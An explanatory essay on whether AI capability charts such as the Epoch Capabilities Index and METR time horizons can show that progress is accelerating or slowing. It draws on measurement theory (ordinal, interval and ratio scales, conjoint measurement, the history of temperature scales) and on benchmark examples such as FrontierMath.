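# Interval scales for AI capability: can we tell whether progress is exponential or slowing?

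## What claims about the speed of progress require of a scale

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by testing each new model and plotting the result against its release date. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each task is called an item, and the score is usually the share of items that the model solves. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models come so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. Partly for that reason, researchers have developed measures that last longer, and people use charts of these measures to judge whether AI is advancing steadily, speeding up or levelling off.

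Two such charts cover the same recent period but look very different. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI derives from results on 41 benchmarks. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the highest ECI score has risen in a roughly straight line, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scores about 143, and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

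The other chart, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, plots time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon grew by 2 hours 20 minutes in eight months and then by 9 hours in the next six, so the line gets steeper on an axis marked in hours.

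People draw opposite conclusions about the pace of AI progress from the ECI and METR's time horizons. When METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 16 hours in May 2026, alarm spread online. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of current AI methods, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off trend on the ECI. In February, Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) had described the general problem that people do arithmetic on scores, looking for inflection points and extending trends, although most scores have no natural units. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis put the ECI and the METR chart side by side to examine further which one shows the pace of progress.

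According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the ECI appeared to correspond to roughly one doubling of the METR horizon when the index launched. If that held across the whole range, every 5-point gain on the ECI would roughly double the horizon. At most one of the two scales could then measure capability (what a system can do, as distinct from its test score) in equal units, and possibly neither does.

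### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association appointed a committee of physicists, mathematicians and psychologists to report on whether it was possible to measure human sensation. The 19 members were still as divided when they issued their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought that they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed to count any assignment of numbers by a consistent rule as measurement, and then to ask what kind of scale the rule produces. The kind of scale depends on how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

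On an **ordinal scale**, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Any increasing transformation, which keeps the order but may stretch or squeeze the gaps between numbers, gives an equally good scale.

On an **interval scale**, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the permitted transformations are x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example. Converting to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, turns the steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C into steps from 50 to 68 °F and from 68 to 86 °F, which are still equal to each other. But 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is not twice 50.

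A **ratio scale** also has a true zero, so only the unit can be chosen freely: x′ = ax. Examples are length, duration and temperature in kelvin, which starts from absolute zero. In kelvin, the same two temperatures are 283.15 and 293.15, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

Stevens also gave a practical test for ruling out types of scale. If a scale still serves its purpose after a constant is added to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still serves its purpose after every value is squared or cubed, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring every score on an AI leaderboard that runs from 0 to 1 keeps the models in the same order, but it can change whether this year's gain is larger than last year's.

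Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted transformation of the numbers in it. They illustrate this with temperatures. Suppose today's maximum is 110 °F and yesterday's was 100 °F. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the readings are 43.3 and 37.8 and the ratio is 1.15, so "10% hotter than yesterday" is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius. Now suppose the temperatures on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise divided by the second is 19/20, or 0.95, in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. An interval scale therefore supports claims about ratios of differences but not about ratios of levels.

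"Meaningless" has a narrow, technical sense here. It is a fact about the score that a model rose from 40% to 60%, but the size of that rise becomes meaningless when someone uses it to say how much the capability grew.

We also can't tell the scale type from the numbers alone. A column of ECI scores looks much like a column of Celsius readings. Suppes and Zinnes argue that one can determine how unique an assignment of numbers is only by knowing which observed relations the numbers represent and which other numbers would have represented them equally well.

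### One history on three axes

Imagine a laboratory that releases one model a year for four years, each better than the last. Three evaluators score the same four models.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Axis B | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Axis C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 |

All three evaluators rank the models in the same order. Progress is steady on Axis A, accelerates on Axis B, and slows almost to a stop on Axis C. B is 2 raised to the power A, and C is 1 − 1/B, both of which are increasing transformations. If the numbers only give the models' order, then "progress is accelerating" is true on one permitted axis and false on the other two, so by the definition above it gives no information about the models.

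All three axes are realistic. Axis A could be an index, Axis B the length of tasks in minutes, and Axis C the share of tasks solved on a benchmark where the failure rate halves every year. An evaluator who had only one of these axes would probably find the shape of the curve on it natural.

Increasing transformations can produce more than these three shapes. They need not follow a simple formula; Suppes and Zinnes give one that sends 1, 3, 5, 7 to −5, 5, 289, 993. An increasing transformation can turn any rising series of scores into any other rising series of the same length. The dates on the horizontal axis can't be transformed this way, because calendar time comes in equal units (Stevens uses it as an example of an interval scale), so the dispute is only about the vertical axis.

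Changing the zero and unit of an interval scale doesn't affect whether progress measured on it is accelerating. If we multiply Axis A by 10 and add 100, the models score 110, 120, 130 and 140, still in equal steps. The same operation on Axis B leaves each gain twice the one before. Progress is therefore steady if Axis A is an interval scale, but accelerating if Axis B is. To decide between these conclusions, an evaluator needs a reason to believe that one axis has equal units and the others do not.

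### Sorting the claims

The table gives the standard scale type that each common claim calls for.

| Claim | Scale |
|---|---|
| "Model B is better than model A" | ordinal |
| "No newer model is better than the old one" (a complete stop) | ordinal |
| "This release was a bigger leap than the last one" | interval |
| "Progress is accelerating", "slowing" or "flattening into a plateau" | interval |
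| "Progress is twice as fast as before" | interval |
| "Models are halfway from this level to that one" | interval |
| "The gains are growing exponentially" | interval |
| "Model B is twice as capable as model A" | ratio |
| "Capability doubles every n months" | ratio |

People use "plateau" for both a slowdown and a complete stop, but the two claims require different things of a scale. Relabelling the axis can turn a tiny gain into a huge one. The step from Year 3 to Year 4, for example, is 0.0625 on Axis C and 8 on Axis B. But relabelling cannot create a gain where there was none, so if no newer model beats the old one, that holds on every axis that keeps the order. The claim that progress has stopped does assume that the test can still register an improvement, which is no longer true once models reach full marks.

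A scale that only puts models in order also supports claims other than rankings. Vaintrob counts milestones ("can a model do X yet?") and lags between kinds of model among the proper uses of benchmark scores. If a cheap model reaches in June the score that an expensive one reached the previous December, the lag is six months however the scores are spaced on the vertical axis, because time is measured on the horizontal axis. She counts "that was a major jump", "AI progress is slowing down" and "more than halfway to superhuman coding" among the improper uses. The last of these is a ratio of differences, the distance covered divided by the whole distance between two levels. In the example, the Year 3 model has come 67% of the way from the first model to the fourth on Axis A, 43% on Axis B and 86% on Axis C.

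Saying that one leap was bigger than another requires slightly less than an interval scale. Only the order of the gaps between values has to be meaningful, and Suppes and Zinnes call a scale with that property hyperordinal. Their example changes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 to 1, 2, 5, 15. The gaps change from 1, 2, 4 to 1, 3, 10. Every comparison between two differences keeps its order, but the second gap goes from twice the first to three times the first. Such a scale can therefore show that one leap was bigger than another, but not that it was twice as big. Whether it can show acceleration depends on the timing of releases. If models are equally spaced in time, the order of the gaps is enough. Real releases are irregular, so comparing speeds means dividing each gain by the months it took, which requires a full interval scale.

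Claims that compare two rates of progress have the greatest need for a full interval scale. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its central finding was that the company's models were improving at close to twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the acceleration was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report moved many people towards shorter forecasts.

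A claim that progress is happening at "twice the rate" compares differences, so it needs no true zero, but it does require a unit at the top of the index to represent the same gain in capability as a unit lower down. If an index reads 100, 110 and 130 in successive years, the second gain is double the first. If the upper end of the axis is compressed so that the last model scores 120, the two gains are equal, though the models' ranking is unchanged. A confidence interval for the slope is calculated in the index's own units, so it doesn't account for whether those units are equal. METR raised a related concern about what its index measures, warning, according to Infobae, that it covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the improvement.

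Statistical noise is a separate problem, which more data can reduce. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that the model is better than its predecessors but that it is hard to say by how much. Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but they would not show whether going from 3 hours to 12 is a larger gain in capability than going from 40 minutes to 3 hours.

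The choice of axis affects even careful tests for acceleration. Epoch AI compared four metrics with straight-line trends from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them, including the logarithm of the METR horizon. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so a horizon that doubles at a constant rate forms a straight line, and only a shortening doubling time counts as acceleration. If the axis were in plain hours, constant doubling would already count as acceleration. In the table, Axis B accelerates, but its logarithm, which is Axis A up to the choice of unit, does not.

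Psychologists routinely average scores that are strictly only ordinal. This breaks Stevens's rules, but he saw no good purpose in outlawing it because it often leads to fruitful results. He added that the error depends on how unequal the intervals are. This is a fair defence of averaging scores on a test whose gaps are roughly even. It is a much weaker defence of a claim that progress is accelerating, because uneven gaps could themselves create the appearance of acceleration.

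### Growing gains and doubling levels

Exponential growth is where interval and ratio claims most often get mixed up. Take Axis B as an interval scale and add 100 to every value. The models now score 102, 104, 108 and 116. No model scores anywhere near double its predecessor, yet the gains are still 2, 4 and 8. In general, suppose that capability follows

C(t) = A + B · 2^(t/T),

where t is time, A and B are constants with B positive, and T is a fixed period. Over successive periods of length T the gains are B, 2B, 4B and so on. A new unit and a new zero change A and B but leave T alone. "The gains double every T months" is therefore a meaningful claim on an interval scale, and "progress is exponential" has a respectable sense there. The level itself doubles every T months only if A is zero, and on an interval scale the position of zero is a convention.

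The ECI's units depend on two anchors that Epoch AI chose for convenience, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Epoch had chosen 10 and 20, GPT-5 would have double the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the frontier would be rising by 7 points a year instead of 14. Epoch therefore treats single ECI values and the absolute slope as meaningless, but treats relative changes in slope as signs of faster or slower progress. This amounts to claiming that the ECI is an interval scale, on which a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. If that claim is right, Epoch can say that the frontier has moved more than twice as fast since September 2024 as the trend for non-reasoning models, at 14 points a year against 6, a ratio that would be the same with any anchors.

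A time horizon is a duration, so it has a true zero. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) again found a doubling time of 196 days for the period to 2025. These are valid statements about task length, and METR's logarithmic axis is valid too. Stevens allowed logarithms only for ratio scales, because on any other scale moving the zero would turn a straight line into a curve.

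Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a syndicated news story, reported that according to METR "AI is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR's measurements show task length doubling over that period, which makes AI twice as good only if capability is proportional to task length, so that a model with a 12-hour horizon is four times as capable as one with a 3-hour horizon. If each doubling of task length instead takes the same increase in capability, the same measurements mean that AI improves by the same amount every seven months.

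## What makes units equal

With length, anyone can check by hand that the units are equal. Two rods are the same length if, side by side, neither sticks out past the other. Four matching rods laid end to end cover four units, and the third adds as much as the first because the two match. Measurement theorists call this joining concatenation. Weight works the same way. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, give the example of two lumps of clay, which weigh as much when pressed into one as they do separately. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, review the theory of such measures, which goes back to Otto Hölder in 1901. Concatenation produces a ratio scale because only the choice of unit is arbitrary.

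Nobody knows how to concatenate abilities, which means combining them so that their amounts add. Two chess players who consult each other don't become one player of twice the strength. Two AI models that each solve half of a benchmark might together solve all of it, or only half if they solve the same tasks. Norman Campbell, a physicist on the British Association's committee, concluded that psychological attributes could not be measured because they could not be concatenated.

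*Fundamental Measurement*, a short note by supporters of the Rasch model (in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty), proposes combining two people's abilities by having them work independently on an item until they agree, rightly or wrongly. If each has odds of 3 to 1 of being right, they will both be right nine times for every time they are both wrong, so the pair's odds are 9 to 1 and its log-odds are the sum of the two individual values. But on an item so hard that each person's odds are 1 to 3, the pair's odds are 1 to 9. The pair does better than its members on easy items and worse on hard ones, so it doesn't behave like a single, more able person.

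### Equal steps from order alone

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that a quantity can have equal units without concatenation. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors jointly determine an outcome, as ability and difficulty determine success on a task. It only requires that we can rank the outcomes.

Suppose an evaluator has two tasks, x and y, and y is harder. Model 1 solves x in 30% of attempts, so the evaluator looks for a model that solves y in 30% of attempts and calls it Model 2. Model 2 solves x in 50% of attempts, so Model 3 has to be one that solves y in 50%. Model 3 solves x in 80% of attempts, and Model 4 solves y in 80%. At each step, the new model's extra ability exactly makes up for the extra difficulty of y, so the steps are equal, and the difficulty gap between the two tasks serves as the unit of measurement.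 Success on x rose by 20 percentage points at the first step and 30 at the second, but the evaluator only checked whether two rates were the same and never used the size of these increases.

This works only if ability and difficulty combine by simple addition or subtraction. Write p(m, x) for the rate at which model m solves task x. We need a number θ(m) for the ability of each model and a number δ(x) for the difficulty of each task, such that

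p(m, x) ≥ p(n, y) exactly when θ(m) − δ(x) ≥ θ(n) − δ(y).

Luce and Tukey proved that such numbers exist if the success rates can be ordered and the order meets certain conditions. Later writers usually state these conditions as the following four.

Single cancellation means that the models rank in the same order on every task, and the tasks rank in the same order for every model. If p(m, x) ≥ p(n, x) for one task x, then p(m, w) ≥ p(n, w) for every task w. Likewise, if p(m, x) ≥ p(m, y) for one model m, then p(n, x) ≥ p(n, y) for every model n.

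Double cancellation concerns three models a, b and c and three tasks x, y and z:

if p(b, z) ≥ p(a, y) and p(c, y) ≥ p(b, x), then p(c, z) ≥ p(a, x).

This follows from adding the two premises, θ(b) − δ(z) ≥ θ(a) − δ(y) and θ(c) − δ(y) ≥ θ(b) − δ(x). θ(b) and δ(y) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves θ(c) − δ(z) ≥ θ(a) − δ(x). In words, if the gain from a to b is at least as large as the step in difficulty from y to z, and the gain from b to c is at least as large as the step from x to y, then the gain from a to c is at least as large as the step from x to z.

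Solvability means that the evaluator can always find the next model. For any model m and tasks x and y, there is a possible model m′ with p(m′, y) = p(m, x). Likewise, for any task x and models m and n, there is a possible task x′ with p(n, x′) = p(m, x).

The Archimedean condition means that enough equal steps will cover any distance. Suppose y is harder than x, and each model in a series satisfies p(mᵢ₊₁, y) = p(mᵢ, x). Then for any model M, the series eventually reaches a model mₙ with p(mₙ, x) ≥ p(M, x).

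When all four conditions hold, θ and δ are fixed except for their zero points and a common unit, so ability and difficulty are both on interval scales. Solvability and the Archimedean condition concern an unlimited supply of possible models and tasks, so no finite set of results can refute them directly. In practice, researchers therefore test the cancellation conditions.

### A table that passes and a table that fails

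Here are three models' success rates on three tasks.

| | Easy (x) | Medium (y) | Hard (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Model B | 82% | 62% | 38% |
| Model C | 95% | 88% | 73% |

The models rank the same in every column and the tasks rank the same in every row, so single cancellation holds. Model B's 38% on the hard task is higher than Model A's 27% on the medium one, and Model C's 88% on the medium task is higher than Model B's 82% on the easy one. Double cancellation then requires Model C to do at least as well on the hard task as Model A does on the easy one, and it does, scoring 73% to Model A's 50%.

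The next table differs in a single cell.

| | Easy (x) | Medium (y) | Hard (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Model B | 82% | 62% | 38% |
| Model C | 95% | 88% | 45% |

The rankings are unchanged and both premises still hold, but Model C now scores 45% on the hard task, below Model A's 50% on the easy one. No set of abilities and difficulties can produce this order by subtracting difficulty from ability. Relabelling the success rates would not help, since the test used only their order. This could happen if the hard task also requires a second skill, such as reading diagrams, in which Model C is hardly better than Model B.

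In the table that passes, the order of the nine rates implies that the gain from A to B and the gain from B to C are each larger than either step in difficulty, but smaller than the two steps combined. The second gain can therefore be anything from just over half the first to just under twice the first, so an evaluator could not tell from this order whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. More models and tasks would narrow the range. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines whether a finite set of results can ever fix the scale completely.

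More data also can't settle whether factors should be added or multiplied. Physicists conventionally multiply them, as with mass and velocity to get momentum, but Luce and Narens (1983) point out that taking logarithms turns such a product into a sum that represents the order equally well. In the earlier example of one history on three axes, Axis B was 2 raised to the power of Axis A. If Axis A met all the conditions with addition, Axis B would meet them with multiplication. We therefore can't use conjoint measurement to tell whether equal steps on Axis A are linear or exponential progress in capability. We could still use it to show that the pace had changed, because a longer step on Axis A is also a larger multiple on Axis B.

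### How temperature got equal degrees

Temperature can't be concatenated either, since pouring water at 20 °C into water at 40 °C doesn't produce water at 60 °C. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses the thermometer to explain the difference between scoring and measuring. The height of the mercury is a score, and we trust it as a measurement of temperature because we understand how mercury expands with heat. The people who built the first thermometers didn't yet understand this. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how they managed without that knowledge.

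The earliest instruments only showed whether one thing was warmer than another. Makers later looked for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, and settled on the freezing and boiling of water. But the boiling point varies with air pressure and the vessel, and in 1777 a Royal Society committee under Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the steam instead of the water.

Two fixed points set the zero and the unit, but they don't make the degrees between them equal. If we mark thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water at 0 and 100 and divide each tube evenly, they agree at both ends but not in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. Likewise, we can't tell from the two anchors of the Epoch Capabilities Index whether its points are equal.

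Finding out which fluid expanded evenly was hard, because plotting a fluid's volume against temperature requires a thermometer one already trusts. In the 1770s Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing water of different temperatures. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give water at 50 degrees, and mercury thermometers read closest to that. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

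In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree across the whole range, even if they were built differently. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, where those made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. The test could rule out a type of thermometer, but passing it didn't prove that the degrees were equal, since thermometers that all stretch the scale in the same way will also agree.

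Thermodynamics provided the reason to call degrees equal. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any particular fluid. He started from Sadi Carnot's theory of an ideal heat engine, whose efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. On Thomson's first scale, a unit of heat that drops by one degree produces the same work anywhere on the scale. By 1854 he had a second definition, the basis of the kelvin, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives out at the lower. Thomson and James Joule also measured how far real gases depart from the ideal, which let them correct the air thermometer.

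Thomson's first scale is a logarithm of his second, so even a theory this strong left physicists to choose between scales, as with Axis A and Axis B. They kept the second, which agrees closely with the air thermometer and makes the gas laws simple. Fixed points had given thermometers a common zero and unit, and Regnault's comparisons had eliminated bad instruments. But only the theory connected a degree to something other than thermometer readings, and AI capability has no such theory so far.

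### Is ability a quantity at all?

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks his field has skipped this work. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) calls a science pathological when its mainstream accepts a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it and doesn't recognise that it has done so. The hypothesis here is that psychological attributes are quantitative, so that differences in mathematical ability, for example, have sizes and not only an order. Michell argues that psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, hardly recognise that this is a hypothesis. He wants them to test it with conditions such as double cancellation.

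*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) answers an earlier version of this argument, from 2000. Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede the point for classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over infinitely many imagined repetitions of the test. Since no data could contradict that definition, the theory never tests the hypothesis. They also agree with Michell that psychologists often add up item scores and call the total a measurement without justification.

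But they argue that item response theory (IRT) is different. An IRT model specifies how the chance of success on each item rises with ability, so its predictions can turn out false, and researchers regularly reject such models because they don't fit. Researchers test several assumptions together: that ability is quantitative, that a single ability explains all the answers, and that the curves relating ability to success have the assumed shape. When a model doesn't fit, it may be hard to tell which assumption was wrong. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that no science tests its hypotheses in isolation. They add that double cancellation in its original form doesn't allow for measurement error, and that the Rasch model is a version of conjoint measurement that does.

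They also question whether double cancellation is the right test. Suppose intelligence is a real quantity, but one item leads some of the more intelligent test-takers to a more complicated answer than the tester intended. That item could be harder than another item for those test-takers but easier for everyone else, so the cancellation conditions would fail even though intelligence is quantitative. Anyone who believes the attribute exists independently of the test should therefore treat the conditions as a useful check in some cases, not as the definition of measurement.

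This is a good answer to the charge of pathology, but it doesn't establish that the units are equal. Suppose an IRT model fits a set of results perfectly. We can stretch the ability scale by any increasing transformation and bend the curves to match, without changing any predicted success rate. The data therefore fit the original and stretched scales equally well. Choosing between them depends on a preference for curves of a certain shape, and so does a claim that AI progress is accelerating.

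### What happened when researchers tested the conditions

Perline and colleagues tested double cancellation on two sets of data. One came from a test that 1,094 Danish military recruits had taken. The other recorded nine yes-or-no facts about released American prisoners, such as whether they had finished school, which the parole board used to predict who would complete parole. A person can't take the same item repeatedly with a fresh mind, so the researchers grouped people by total score and used the share of each group that passed an item as the success rate. (AI models avoid this difficulty, because an evaluator can restart a model and give it the same task a hundred times.)

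They then checked every combination of three score groups and three items, as in the tables above. Double cancellation failed in 690 of the 2,916 combinations that actually tested it (24%) in the parole data, and in 625 of 5,586 (11%) in the recruits' data. For comparison, they cite an experiment on the loudness of sounds with failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. Some failures would occur by chance, since some score groups contained only 10 or 15 people, and the method could not separate chance failures from real violations.

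Perline and colleagues also used a computer to search for the increasing transformation that made the data as additive as possible. The correlation between the resulting ability estimates and those of the Rasch model was 0.997 in the parole data and 0.990 in the recruits' data. This reassured them about the model, even where it fitted poorly. But correlation is not very sensitive to spacing. Axis A and Axis B correlate at 0.96, although progress is steady on one and accelerates on the other.

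Later methods allow for chance. George Karabatsos's 2001 method estimates success rates assuming the conditions hold, so researchers can check whether the observed rates differ from those estimates by more than chance would explain. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2012) improved this method and tested it on simulated data. The improved method behaved reasonably on data built to satisfy the conditions and could distinguish such data from data built to violate them. When Domingue applied it to real test results, an existing test scale that had seemed to satisfy the conditions under Karabatsos's method failed.

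Domingue also examined how much unequal units affect a study's conclusions. When he applied the Rasch model to certain data that didn't fit it, the estimates bunched together at the lower end of the scale. This had little effect on the conclusions in his simulations of school comparisons and educational interventions. On a chart of AI progress, the same distortion could make steady progress appear to speed up as models left that region. The effect might also be larger than in his simulations, because the models on such a chart range from ones that fail nearly all the tasks to ones that solve most of them.

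Running this check on AI requires results from many models. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* finds that Domingue's method is weak with 250 test-takers but works fairly consistently with 1,000. Truong and Koyejo describe two collections of AI results. The collection from the HELM benchmark suite has 217,268 questions but only 172 models. The one from the Open LLM Leaderboard has 21,176 questions and 4,416 models, but it covers only open models, so it leaves out many frontier models.

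### Can a scale be justified by its use?

Some statisticians think the demand is misplaced. Frederic Lord made fun of it in his 1953 paper *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, in which a professor sells shirt numbers to the university's football players from a vending machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low, and a statistician averages them and shows that chance is very unlikely to have produced such a low result. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels and nobody may average them. The statistician replies that arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

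Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson argued in 1993 that the type of scale depends on the question as well as on the data. In their example, guests at a reception received consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door. When 126 won, one guest compared it with her own ticket, using the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using the same number as a count. Testing organisations take a similarly practical view. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2026), a chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement*, describes a reporting scale as one that a testing programme establishes and maintains so that people interpret scores appropriately.

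These examples show that a rule based on scale type alone is too strict. Lord's statistician was right to take an average, because he wanted to know whether someone had tampered with the machine, which is a question about the numbers themselves. Similarly, a forecaster predicting next year's score on an index can fit whatever curve predicts it best. But the guest at the reception could treat 126 as a count only because she knew the organisers had handed out the tickets in order. To treat a ten-point gain as an amount of capability, we would similarly need to know how points on the index relate to capability.

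This problem has already come up in American education, where value-added models judge schools and teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise. Ballou (2009) explains in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that these models need a scale with equal units. Without equal units, an arbitrary choice of scale can change which group of pupils appears to have gained more.

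## Why benchmark scores give order but not size

A percentage score is on a ratio scale of tasks solved. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks solves twice as many as one that solves 30, and zero means none. But the score isn't on a ratio scale of capability, because it depends on which tasks the designers chose. Suppose they add 100 tasks so easy that both models solve them all. The scores become 80% and 65%, so the better model's score is now 1.23 times the other's instead of twice, although neither model has changed.

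### One advance on three benchmarks

The choice of tasks changes the gaps between scores just as easily. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by one step of ability a year for five years, and we know that the steps are equal. Every task has one of five difficulty levels, and a model solves all the tasks up to its own level. Three teams each write a benchmark of 100 tasks.

| | Tasks at levels 1 to 5 | Scores in years 1 to 5 | Apparent progress |
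|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark P | 5, 10, 60, 15, 10 | 5, 15, 75, 90, 100 | a leap, then a plateau |
| Benchmark Q | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 40, 70, 85, 95, 100 | slowing |
| Benchmark R | 5, 10, 15, 30, 40 | 5, 15, 30, 60, 100 | accelerating |

All three benchmarks rank the five models correctly. But each year's gain is just the number of tasks at the difficulty level the newest model has reached. Benchmark P shows a 60-point gain because it has 60 tasks of medium difficulty.

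More generally, let θ(t) be ability at time t and F(θ) the share of tasks with difficulty at or below θ. The score is S(t) = F(θ(t)), and it rises at the rate

S′(t) = f(θ) · θ′(t),

where f, the derivative of F, is the density of tasks around the model's current level. To find the speed of ability, θ′, we have to divide the speed of the score by this density. Real models don't succeed on everything below a sharp threshold, which smooths the curve, but the density still matters. And to know the density, we first have to place the tasks on a scale of difficulty with equal units, which is the thing we were missing. Writing 20 tasks for each level doesn't help unless we already know that the levels are equally far apart.

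FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Vaintrob considers a jump of 20 percentage points on the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical skill, or the model could have acquired one missing skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. To find out, someone has to look at which problems the model solved, and she argues that the benchmark is then serving as a collection of test cases rather than as a measure.

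The table is also based on the assumption that the same tasks are hard for every model. Vaintrob describes a different pattern, which she roughly saw in two of Google's Gemini 3 models. One model solves about 40% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% of Tier 4, while the other solves 60% and 5%. The second model scores higher overall unless Tier 4 makes up more than 57% of the problems. So the choice of tasks can also change the models' order.

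Even equal scores can come from solving different problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice. The model solved 13% of the problems each time, but not all the same ones, and it solved 17% in at least one run.

### Floors, ceilings and faulty tasks

If ability in the example rises by a sixth step and then a seventh, all three scores stay at 100. Testers call this a ceiling effect. A benchmark also has a floor, where models of different ability all score zero. At the floor or ceiling, scores don't even show the order of the models, which is one reason researchers combine many benchmarks into a single index.

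The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from near the floor to the ceiling in 14 months. The best model scored about 5% at launch in July 2025. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, one problem short of full marks. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI then reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!") that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

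The last part of this rise reflects both better models and a corrected test. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. In June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 faults had made graders reject correct answers, even a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% and Astra's 97.6% to better models. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version while the rankings stayed similar.

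The case does show a large advance in one sense, since a model can now solve nearly all of a set of research-level problems that were almost entirely out of reach in July 2025. But it doesn't show whether mathematical ability rose faster in 2026 than in 2025, or that progress slowed at the end. Digital Applied puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at roughly 88% on the corrected tier in June, so no later model could gain more than about 12 points, however much better it was.

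Small benchmarks also give rough scores. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. Epoch doesn't consider even this 30-point difference statistically significant.

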